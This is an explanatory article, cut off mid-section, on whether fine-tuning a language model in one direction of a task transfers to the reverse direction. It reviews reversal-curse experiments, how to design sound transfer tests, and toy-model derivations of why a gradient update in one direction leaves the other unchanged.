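# Does fine-tuning a language model on an inverse task transfer to the forward task?

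## Forward tasks, inverse tasks and how transfer between them is tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, which lets it continue a story, answer a question or translate a sentence. Developers first train it on a huge body of general text (pretraining), then often train it further on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). Many tasks come in pairs that run in opposite directions, such as translating English into French and French into English, or naming the author of a novel and naming the novel an author wrote. If fine-tuning on one task in a pair also improves the model on the other, the training has transferred.

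Transfer between forward and inverse tasks matters when the training data can't easily be reversed. Anyone with English–French sentence pairs can swap the columns and train on both directions. But much of the knowledge a model learns appears in only one order, inside running text, and nobody has marked in advance which reversed questions people will later ask. In those cases, either transfer happens on its own or someone has to arrange for it.

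In a forward task and its inverse, the input of each is the output of the other. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Supervised Learning*, call such tasks dual and give speech recognition and speech synthesis as an example. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (2016) adds question answering and question generation, as on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where contestants get the answer and supply the question. "Forward" means the direction people usually ask or compute, but an experimenter can train on either one. The trained direction is the one in the fine-tuning data, and the held-out direction is the opposite one, which the experimenter only tests.

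### Four kinds of pair

The simplest pair is a stored fact and its reversal. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, made up celebrities for this purpose, among them one Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". One task supplies the name and asks for the description; the other supplies the description and asks for the name. (The "curse" is the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A in answer to a question about B.)

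Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, write a fact as aRb, where R is the relation between a and b, and its reversal as bR⁻¹a. Reversing a fact often requires inverting the relation as well as swapping the names. Swapping only the names in "Plato taught Aristotle" gives a false statement; the correct inverse is "Aristotle was Plato's pupil". "Tereshkova was the first woman in space" works in both directions because it describes only one person, whereas "Tereshkova was a cosmonaut" does not, since there have been many cosmonauts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that if the forward fact does not support the reversed question, the test may be measuring inappropriate over-reversal instead of reversal.

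Translation comes closest to being a symmetric task. Xia and colleagues note that a sentence loses almost no information in translation, whereas an image classifier reduces a photograph to a single label, from which no image generator can recover that particular photograph. Tests of reversed translation also measure the transfer of a skill more than of a memory, because they use new sentences, whereas a test of a reversed fact uses a fact from the training data.

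In *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of short Python functions, Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) ask models either to predict a function's output (the forward task) or to find an input that produces a given output (the inverse task). One of their functions removes every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e" from the end of what remains. It turns both "xxxxaaee" and "xxxxaae" into "xxxxaa", because both strings end in "e" and the first step removes nothing. The inverse question therefore has more than one right answer, and Gu and colleagues accept any input that works. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment* (2025) treats predicting the output as deduction, which follows the program step by step to its result, and finding an input as the opposite kind of reasoning, abduction, which works back from the result to a possible cause.

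Producing a behaviour and describing or judging it are the loosest pair of forward and inverse tasks. In one task from *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model learns to print the results of biased coin flips and then has to state the probability of heads. Here the forward task is to produce instances of a rule, and the inverse task is to infer the rule from them. Judging is an even looser inverse than describing. For example, a model trained to write polite replies might be asked whether someone else's reply is polite, but a one-word verdict contains much less information than a reply, so the input and output are not really swapped.

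A paraphrase keeps the same input and output and changes only the wording. For example, "Daphne Barrington, known far and wide for being the acclaimed director of…" still puts the name before the description. This definition is narrower than the everyday one, under which "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" would also count as a paraphrase of the original sentence. For a model that reads from left to right, that sentence is the inverse task.

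### How the training works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to raise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. Lv and colleagues point out that when *a* always comes before *b*, this training raises p(*b*|*a*) but does not guarantee that p(*a*|*b*) will rise.

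Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on example inputs and outputs. According to the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to produce responses and not prompts. If the prompt is an English sentence and the response is its French translation, the loss does not train the model to produce the English sentence, which the held-out French-to-English direction requires.

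Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, trains a model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program checks each one. Correct answers earn a fixed reward and wrong ones earn zero, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. The method needs a checker but no worked solution. It therefore suits the inverse task of finding an input that gives a known output, since a program can check a proposed input by running the function once, even though finding the input may be hard.

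All three methods store information in the weights. A prompt can also supply information without changing the weights. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) calls the first in-weights learning and the second in-context learning. If the prompt contains "Plato taught Aristotle", a model asked for Aristotle's teacher can read the answer from the prompt. Without that sentence, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Whether a model can reverse a fact may therefore depend on whether the fact is in the prompt or only in the weights.

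### What Bayes' rule leaves open

Imagine a device with two settings, a and b, that prints either 1 or 0. On setting a it prints 1 with probability 0.9, and on setting b with probability 0.3. In symbols, p(1|a) = 0.9 and p(1|b) = 0.3. A model that has learned these two numbers has mastered the forward task. The inverse task is to look at a printed 1 and say which setting produced it, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

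p(a|1) = p(1|a)p(a) / [p(1|a)p(a) + p(1|b)p(b)]

If the two settings are equally common, this comes to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If the device is on setting a a tenth of the time, it comes to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. The best guess changes from a to b even though the forward probabilities stay the same.

So even perfect knowledge of the forward task does not determine the inverse. The inverse also depends on the prior, meaning how common each input is, and a fine-tuning set can easily misrepresent it. If b is nine times as common as a in the world, training on equal numbers of a and b examples does not teach the model that. Xia and colleagues state the general constraint linking the two directions as P(x)P(y|x) = P(y)P(x|y), since both sides equal the probability of seeing x and y together. Two models trained separately, one per direction, are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

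An exception arises when only one input can produce the output. If setting b never prints 1, then p(a|1) = 1 under any prior with p(a) > 0. Berglund and colleagues meant each of their descriptions to fit exactly one person, so their forward facts do contain the answers to the reverse questions, but the model still has to compute those answers. To apply Bayes' rule, it would have to try the description against every name it has stored, and nothing in next-token prediction on forward sentences requires that search. A failure on a one-to-one fact therefore needs a different explanation from a wrong guess about which of several plausible inputs produced an output.

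### What a sound transfer test needs

Suppose a model gets half its answers right in the held-out direction. On its own that number says almost nothing about transfer.

A test of transfer needs a score from the same model before fine-tuning. If the facts are invented, that score should be at chance. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, even build facts out of nonsense words ("femp are more dangerous than glon") to keep pretraining from helping. But this baseline can be too easy to beat. *Connecting the Dots* warns that models often refuse to answer such odd questions before fine-tuning, which lowers their scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

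Transfer studies also need to test the trained direction, using wordings that were not in the training data, because a model could otherwise pass by reciting what it memorized. If the model fails this test, its failure in the other direction is uninformative because it had nothing to transfer.

To test a held-out direction, the training data must exclude the reversed form of every tested item. The model may still see other facts in both orders, which gives it a chance to learn that facts of this kind can be reversed. Berglund and colleagues add a set of such facts. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Latent learning*, training on 20,000 forward relations and 19,800 of their reversals, then testing on the remaining 200 reversals.

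Accuracy has to be compared with the score that random answers would earn. A model that guesses among 30 names is right 3.3% of the time, and one that guesses among four multiple-choice options is right 25% of the time. *Connecting the Dots* uses a different baseline for its 19 unknown functions. It asks about one function and counts how often the model gives the definition of another. A model that always outputs the same one of the 19 definitions, whatever the question, scores 1/19. Accuracy can also miss weak transfer, so Berglund and colleagues compare the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set. This comparison would show a small shift even if the model's top answer never changed.

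Fine-tuning on almost anything can make a model answer more briefly, keep to the expected format or stop refusing. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this format learning from acquiring a capability. To separate the two, a test of transfer needs a control, a second copy of the model trained on equally many examples in the same format but with unrelated content. In an invented example, if the model's held-out score rises from 40% to 50% and the control's rises from 40% to 48%, only 2 of the 10 points are evidence of transfer between the two directions.

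For stored facts, *Latent learning* sets out four questions that also help to locate a failure. Two are in the forward direction and ask whom Plato taught, once with "Plato taught Aristotle" in the prompt and once without. The other two are in the reverse direction and ask who taught Aristotle, again with and without that sentence. A model that fails only the reverse question without the sentence has stored the fact and can reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt, but cannot reverse it from memory.

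### Elicitation, acquisition and strict reversal

Even with all these controls, a gain may reflect either elicitation, where training brings out an ability the model already had, or acquisition, where training teaches it something new. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish these by the model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Elicitation makes behaviours in this set more frequent, while acquisition (which they call "creation") enlarges the set. For example, a correct translation that appeared in 3 out of 100 samples before training was already in this set, even if the model's first answer was always wrong.

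Their account also shows why elicitation can look like learning. When training rewards good answers but penalises drift from the original model, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. A rare answer with a high reward can become the usual one, while an answer that started with practically no probability will still almost never appear. Li and Liu stress that the name of the training method doesn't settle whether the model learned something new, because SFT on a stronger model's solutions can add new abilities and reinforcement learning may only amplify existing ones.

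The starting score also can't show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability or taught it, because a hidden ability and an absent one can both score zero. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model had to absorb. For each training example, they take the model's loss just before it trains on that example and subtract the finished model's average loss on fresh examples, then add up the differences. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and reports that elicitation requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching. A large gain from a handful of examples therefore suggests elicitation. How much of fine-tuning in general is elicitation is still disputed. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has argued for an "elicitation theory" of all training after pretraining, but now expects it to hold only for lighter training recipes.

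For inverse pairs, it matters whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or teaches it something new. A large pretrained model has been trained on plenty of English and French text, so fine-tuning it to translate one way may bring out an existing ability to translate the other way. Berglund and colleagues invented Daphne Barrington, so the pretraining data contained nothing about her. Finding transfer between translation directions but not between directions of a fact about Barrington would therefore not be a contradiction.

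A reversal of a fact is strict if no chain of other trained facts leads to the answer, so the model has to invert the trained fact itself. It is non-strict if such a chain exists. For example, if the training data contain "birds include eagles", the test might ask what kind of animal an eagle is. If the data also contain "eagles have wings", the model can get from eagles to birds through wings without inverting anything. Lampinen and colleagues, who give this example, call the route associative if not logical.

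Experimenters can choose wrong answers that make it harder for a model to find the right one by indirect routes. In one version of the *Latent learning* data, the wrong options come from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right one. This makes shared features much less useful, since knowing that the answer has wings doesn't help if every option has them. With invented people, it is simpler to give each person a single isolated fact. With real people and places, it is nearly impossible to guarantee that there are no indirect routes, because experimenters would have to search all of the pretraining text for them.

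## Fine-tuning on invented facts and asking for them in reverse

Isolated facts about invented people are a strict test of reversal. Berglund and colleagues built their main experiment on such facts, and much of the later work repeats that experiment or changes one part of it.

### Thirty celebrities in one order

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions, then paired them at random and split the pairs into three groups of 30. The first group always puts the name before the description, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington. The second puts the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). The third gives each fact in both orders, in separate documents. Each fact has 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents.

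They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on this set at four sizes and asked about each fact in ten wordings that the training data did not contain. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer this often:

| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

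The 50.0% partly reflects the scoring, since a long description is harder to match word for word than a name. The reverse scores are below the 3.3% expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues found why when they repeated the experiment on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When asked for a name, their fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in training, such as Uriah Hawthorne, over names that had come before one, such as Daphne Barrington.

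The models' probabilities didn't show even a weak association with the correct name. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned each size of GPT-3 three times, and the probability of the correct name did not differ significantly from that of a random name in any of the 12 runs. If anything, the random name did slightly better, with a higher average log-probability in 11 of them.

A smaller experiment on Meta's Llama-7B kept the name fixed and varied the description. The researchers trained on 30 variations of the Barrington sentence using prompt tuning, which learns a few artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Afterwards, the model assigned her name about the same probability when given her own description as when given someone else's.

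More data didn't help either. With 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained direction and 0% in reverse. This run computed the loss on the whole text, so the usual practice of leaving prompts out of the loss can't explain the failure.

Newer models fail in the same way. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained model with a billion parameters had near-zero success on reversals after fine-tuning on forward facts alone. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026), Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, scored close to 0% on the invented celebrities and on nonsense comparisons. Both models are small by 2026 standards. The evidence on larger recent models comes from facts they learned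 in pretraining, which is a looser test.

### Reversing an instruction

In another experiment by Berglund and colleagues, the training data consists of instructions instead of facts. The instructions use 1,100 invented pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web", and are written in two versions with the same meaning. One version puts the question first, instructing the model to answer a given question with a given answer. The other puts the answer first, instructing the model to give that answer when it sees that question.

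For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also include the question followed by its answer, to demonstrate how to follow the instruction. The test uses the remaining 100 pairs, for which the training data include only the instruction. Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answered over 80% of the test questions correctly when the question came first in the instruction, and under 7% when the answer came first.

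Even that 7% probably isn't evidence of weak transfer. The answers are related in subject to the questions, so a model can sometimes be right by repeating an answer it learned for something else. The score also drifted between 0% and 7% during training without settling.

### Learning the facts from scratch

A model might learn facts differently in pretraining than in fine-tuning, which adds a little knowledge to a model already trained on a lot of text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography starts with the person's name ("Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996"), then gives their birthplace, university, major, employer and employer's city.

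When the training data held five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled, a model fine-tuned on forward-direction questions about half the people correctly answered over 96% of such questions about the other half.

The inverse questions supply the details and ask for the name. Some have no single right answer, since several people can share a birthday, but others give every detail in the biography and ask only for the first name. Accuracy was near zero even on those. It stayed there whether the model learned the questions after the biographies or alongside them, and even with 50 times as much data and models 5.5 times as large. Accuracy rose only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some details before the name, which meant the questions no longer reversed the order in the biographies.

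They conclude from this that left-to-right language models cannot perform inverse search at all unless the training data contain the reversed order. Their results support this well for isolated facts, but not for facts in general, as later experiments on family trees showed.

### Does it help to see other facts in both orders?

A model trained only on sentences that put Daphne Barrington's name first has no particular basis for predicting the reverse sentence, unless other facts have taught it that such sentences can be reversed. Berglund and colleagues included a group of 30 facts in both orders to teach this, but the reverse scores stayed at zero.

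Thirty examples are not many, but the instruction experiment has 1,000 demonstrated pairs, each appearing once with the answer first and once with the question first. In Allen-Zhu and Li's design, 50,000 people, half of the total, have their names at the start of a biography and again at the end of an inverse question. The models learned to name these people but still could not name the other 50,000.

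Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025), in *RECALL*, trained an 8-layer transformer (the standard type of network behind language models) on three-token sequences instead of natural language. The tokens stand for an entity, a relation and a feature, in that order, as in "John kicks ball". A separate relation token marks the inverse, as in "ball is-kicked-by John". The training data contained every fact in the forward direction and half of them in the inverse direction too. The model scored 0 on the inverses of the other half.

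They then added word-for-word backward copies ("ball kicks John") of the facts the model had already learned in both directions. The score was still 0. It reached 100 only when they also added backward copies of the tested facts, which meant the model had seen "ball" before "John" during training.

Coda-Forno and colleagues report the same outcome for the *Latent learning* data of Lampinen and colleagues, where the model sees all but 200 of the 20,000 facts in both directions. The facts use only 20 relations, so the model sees about a thousand reversible examples of each. A model trained from scratch on next-token prediction scored near 0% on the missing reversals.

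So a shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure on isolated facts. Knowing the rule might not be enough either. A model could learn that "X kicks Y" implies "Y is kicked by X" and still be unable to recall that John kicked a particular ball when asked about the ball, if training stored only the association from John to the ball.

### The same facts in the prompt

The models can still reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put each fact into the prompt with three worked examples and asked for it in reverse. GPT-3 was right 100% of the time at almost every size, and the smallest version's worst score was 96.67%.

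However, copying from a prompt that contains just the relevant fact is easy, while fine-tuning has to handle thousands of documents at once. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving Gemini 1.5 Flash the entire celebrity training set, either as fine-tuning data or as one long prompt. They tested whether the model gave the correct name a higher probability than three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored close to 25% before seeing the data, nearly 100% with the data in the prompt, and near zero after fine-tuning on the same data.

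The gap is smaller in their other tests. One test uses 100 comparisons of nonsense words such as femp and glon, with each comparison repeated in ten training examples. The model has to choose between the correct reversal and its opposite. The prompt still beat fine-tuning, but the nonsense words seem to be part of the reason the gap was smaller, because the model also got much worse at using the long prompt when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with made-up words.

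They also tried syllogisms, in which the model has to combine two statements. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" it should conclude that all troff are yomp. There were 69 training examples, and the model had to pick the right conclusion from six, so guessing would score about 17%. Fine-tuning did better than chance here, unlike on the celebrities, though the prompt did much better still. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that some syllogisms can be solved by word association, because a model that has often seen X near Y and Y near Z may come to expect X near Z even without following the logic.

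The advantage of putting the facts in the prompt also depends on how well a model handles long prompts. On a larger set of connected facts, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did better on some inferences, including syllogisms, after fine-tuning than with the documents in its prompt. Fine-tuning also worked better when the researchers first had a model write out the implications of the training data and added them to the training set.

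### Multiple-choice questions change the result

A model that can't produce a name might still recognise it. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on Berglund and colleagues' one-direction facts. They then asked each question twice, once as an open question and once with four answer options. The score for open questions is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the reply. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring of the six models to the highest.

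| Order in the training data | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | description | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | name (reverse) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | name | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | description (reverse) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

The open questions reproduce the reversal curse. On multiple-choice questions, however, models trained on name-first facts do as well in reverse as forwards. Models trained on description-first facts do no better than guessing, even on questions they can answer without options. For example, such a model answers "Uriah Hawthorne" when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but may well pick someone else when given four names to choose from.

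Lin and colleagues attribute both results to the models' tendency to recall facts starting from names. When they asked the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the facts about the invented celebrities began with a name about 70% to 100% of the time. Although one model was trained on the sentence about Hawthorne, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and then chose Pendleton. Measurements inside the models also showed that the names in a question influenced the final choice more than the descriptions did, which is consistent with this explanation.

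This tendency is hard to remove with more training. Scores stayed at chance even after twenty passes through the description-first data instead of three. Training on multiple-choice questions about other celebrities improved answers only about those celebrities.

Lin and colleagues interpret the high reverse scores in the second row as showing that the models have learned that a name and its description refer to the same person, and only have trouble recalling the name. But a model that had stored only the link from name to description could score just as well. If Daphne Barrington is among the options, the model can recall her description from her name, as it was trained to do, and check that description against the question.

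Lampinen and colleagues' scores fit this second reading. They also had the model choose among four names, but they compared the names' probabilities without showing the names in the prompt. With no name to start from, the fine-tuned model scored near zero.

### Real people and newer models

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 for the reversal curse without fine-tuning it. They took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb and asked the model for their parents. It could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it ten times to name a child of each parent, and counted a success if the celebrity came up at least once. GPT-4 succeeded for 33% of the pairs. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Cruise as her son.

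This is the best-known illustration of the reversal curse and the weakest of the three experiments. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 trained on, so the test can't establish that it had seen these facts in only one order. The list contains only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction, and choosing them that way would produce some gap even in a model with no trouble reversing facts. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to be careful with information about private individuals, and a celebrity's mother is often one. Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent, but that result doesn't resolve the other two problems.

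In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and kept only those with a single right answer in each direction. The answer to a direct question is whatever comes second in the Wikipedia passage, and the answer to a reverse question is whatever comes first. They compared the two only on facts that a model could complete when given the original passage up to the missing word, so the model had probably stored those facts.

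Twelve of the 13 models did slightly worse on the reverse questions. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

The gap is 9 points here but almost the whole scale for invented celebrities, probably because "reverse" means something weaker here. The Wikipedia passage gives a fact in one order, but a model trained on much of the internet may also have learned it from text that gives the other order. Text can also return to an earlier phrase. In Nwadike and colleagues' main experiments, a small model learned sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. Given 264, it could get back to 155 by first producing 79, which also came before 155 in the sequence. Titles and refrains have the same effect in real text. The phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" occurs 73 times in the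 Wikipedia article about the American anthem, and each occurrence can lead from a later passage back to an earlier one.

The gap between forward and reverse recall reappears for text that rarely occurs in the other order. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, it supplied the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form, where the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. They take this as evidence that the models have stored the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. This inference is open to the same doubt as Lin and colleagues' because the options let a model work forwards from each candidate.

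### Arbitrary pairings and connected facts

Using invented celebrities gives the researcher full control over what the model has read about them. But the pairing of name and film is arbitrary, so a model that hasn't stored the link from film to name has no rule or clue to infer it from.

Fine-tuning can do better on reversals when the invented facts are related to one another. Lampinen and colleagues built a set of 110 categories of animals and objects, in which each category inherits properties from those above it, and again replaced the words with nonsense. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles about these categories. This time fine-tuning alone gave above-chance scores on reversals, though still well below the model's scores with the articles in its prompt. The wrong options used properties that belonged to something else in the data, so recognizing a familiar word wasn't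 enough to answer correctly. The most likely explanation is that the model took the indirect route from eagles to birds by way of wings.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found a much larger effect in models trained from scratch on family trees. They invented 1,000 families of ten people each. For half of the families, they included every relation in the training data. For the rest, they left out who is whose father or mother but kept the sons, daughters, siblings and spouses. They then tested whether the models could name the missing parents.

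The researchers trained 27 models with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small and tends to discourage rote memorisation. All 27 learned the training data perfectly. With little or no weight decay, every model did poorly on the missing parents. With more, some models still failed and others came close to 100%, depending partly on the random starting point.

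This isn't a pure reversal by the strict definition. If the data include the facts that Emily's husband is Julian and that her son is Tom, they imply that Tom's father is Julian, and no sentence about Julian has to be reversed. The shared surname also helps by narrowing the father down to three men. But each of these inferences needs a step from a child to a parent, and the training data for the tested families never state a relation in that direction, so the successful models must have learned to reverse some relation. Kim and colleagues' result contradicts the broad claim, made by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Nwadike and colleagues, that next-token training can never produce this ability.

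The relevant difference between the family trees and the three-token facts is probably how much the facts constrain one another. Each family member appears in several relations, and the same pattern recurs in a thousand families, so a model that learns the pattern can compress the data instead of memorising each line. Random pairs of names and films can't be compressed. Translating a sentence or inverting a program is closer to the family trees in this respect, because the output usually contains a lot of information about the input.

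## Why a weight update in one direction leaves the other unchanged

After fine-tuning on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, a language model is no more likely than before to name her when asked about her film. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how that can happen.

### One training step by hand

This section uses a toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens: two names, Barrington and Hawthorne, and their works, Journey and Melodies. The model reads one token and predicts the next. The input for token a is a one-hot vector e_a, a column with a 1 in that token's position and zeros elsewhere. The model's only parameters are a four-by-four matrix W. Multiplying W by e_a gives each possible next token a score (a logit). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total.

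Multiplying W by e_a selects column a, so each column holds the model's predictions for one input and doesn't affect its predictions for any other.

Now train the model on one pair, a → b. The loss is −log p_b, where p_b is the probability of b. Its gradient is p − e_b with respect to the scores, and (p − e_b)e_aᵀ with respect to W. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, so one step with learning rate η changes them by

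ΔW = η(e_b − p)e_aᵀ

The factor e_aᵀ is zero everywhere except at position a, so the step changes only column a. The reverse question has b as its input, so the model's output depends on column b, which the step leaves unchanged.

For example, if every weight starts at zero, every probability is 25%. With η set to 1, one step on Barrington → Journey adds 0.75 to Journey's weight in the Barrington column and subtracts 0.25 from the other three. The probability of Journey after Barrington rises from 25% to 48%, while the probability of Barrington after Journey stays at 25%. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* proves that if this training goes on forever, the forward probability approaches 1 and the reverse probability stays at exactly one divided by the size of the vocabulary.

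Seeing facts about other people in both orders doesn't help a model reverse a fact it has seen in only one order. Training on Hawthorne and Melodies in both orders fills their columns but leaves Journey's column empty. The larger models that saw thousands of other facts in both orders failed in the same way.

Real networks break several of the toy model's assumptions, including one-hot inputs. They represent token a by an embedding, a vector u_a of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the embeddings of different tokens overlap a little. The update becomes η(e_b − p)u_aᵀ, which shifts the scores for the reverse question, where b is the input, by η(u_a·u_b)(e_b − p). When the overlap u_a·u_b is positive, this raises the score of b itself, which makes the model slightly more likely to follow "Journey" with "Journey". The name's score rises only if the model also uses the embeddings to score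 its outputs, and then the increase is roughly proportional to the overlap squared. For random unit vectors with 768 entries, a common size, the squared overlap averages 1/768.

Training a language model also changes its embeddings, whereas the toy model's inputs are fixed. Many models use the same embedding for a token as input and as output. Training such a model to produce b therefore changes the vector it receives when b appears in a question.

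Finally, a real network has many layers, and their weights serve every input at once. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, work out the effect for a layer that turns names into internal representations. Suppose that names a and b activate the layer's neurons in patterns α and β. A training step that involves both names changes the representation of a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

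The ∂L/∂a term reduces a's own errors. The ∂L/∂b term comes from b's errors and grows with the overlap between the two patterns, which might be large for two people with the same surname. Updates in real networks therefore spread between entities whose names look alike, regardless of who directed what.

The toy model thus explains why reversal isn't automatic, but it can't show that reversal is impossible in a real network.

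### Proofs for slightly larger models

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved similar results for models that relax some of these assumptions. One of their models uses random overlapping embeddings with d entries each. It trains on many pairs in both orders and on a single pair in one order only. If d is large enough, then with high probability

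L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t during training. Here L is the training loss, L_rev is the loss on the one missing reversal, and ε can be any small positive number, though a smaller ε needs a larger d. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves at least 93% of the reverse loss. The leak through overlapping embeddings exists but is negligible.

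The theorem also covers a model that starts from pretrained weights, provided it initially gives the new pairs roughly chance probabilities. Zhu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning fails even on a model that already understands the concept of reversal. This inference goes further than the theorem, whose starting condition concerns only the probabilities of the new pairs and doesn't require the model to understand reversal.

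Their other proof concerns a one-layer transformer and three-token sentences, such as "A → B" and its inverse "B ← A". As training continues, the probability of B after "A →" approaches 1. For a pair seen only in that order, the probability of A after "B ←" never exceeds 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size. As in the toy model, the prediction depends on a single row of a matrix, the row for the entity in the question, and that row stays at zero if the entity has never appeared as an input.

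As a side effect, this simplification stops the arrow from influencing the answer, so the one-layer model can't represent the rule that ← inverts →, whatever data it trains on. Its failure therefore doesn't show that a model able to represent the rule would fail to learn it.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments partly fill this gap. They trained a 24-layer GPT-2-type transformer from scratch on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. It learned the training data almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing reversals. The effect of each entity on its partner's score was large in every trained direction and close to zero in the missing ones. The results were the same with 12 or 48 layers, vocabularies of 20 to 2,000 tokens, and names of two or three tokens. The trained embeddings were also nearly perpendicular to each other, as the theory assumes.

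The same kind of proof applies to chains of facts. A one-layer model that learns A → B and B → C separately doesn't become more likely to give C when asked directly where A leads. It has to write down B first. Zhu and colleagues found an exception in their larger models. When the three entities in a chain shared a token, as if they were named A7, B7 and C7, the model learned the pattern and completed chains it hadn't seen. Regularity in the data helped, as it did with the invented family trees.

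### Adding sentences that state nothing new

Ma and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer with more realistic weights. Attention layers multiply two matrices, W_O and W_V, instead of using a single matrix W. Every input passes through W_O, so training on a → b also changes the output for b. The proof therefore can't rely on the update leaving the reverse question's answer unchanged, and has to show where training ends up instead.

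Many different weights can fit the same training data. In this model, gradient descent tends towards the solution whose combined matrix has the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A small nuclear norm roughly means the matrix contains few independent patterns. Ma and colleagues prove that, with forward facts alone, the block of the matrix for reverse questions ends up empty, so the entry linking each b to its own a is no larger than the entries linking it to every other a. If asked for Bob's wife, the model gives every wife in the data the same score.

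Their remedy is to add sentences that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call this an identity bridge, a term from earlier work on two-step reasoning. The sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. A case with one couple shows why they might help anyway. Ignore the words for the relations and let g be the weight that the reverse question needs:

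| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | g |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

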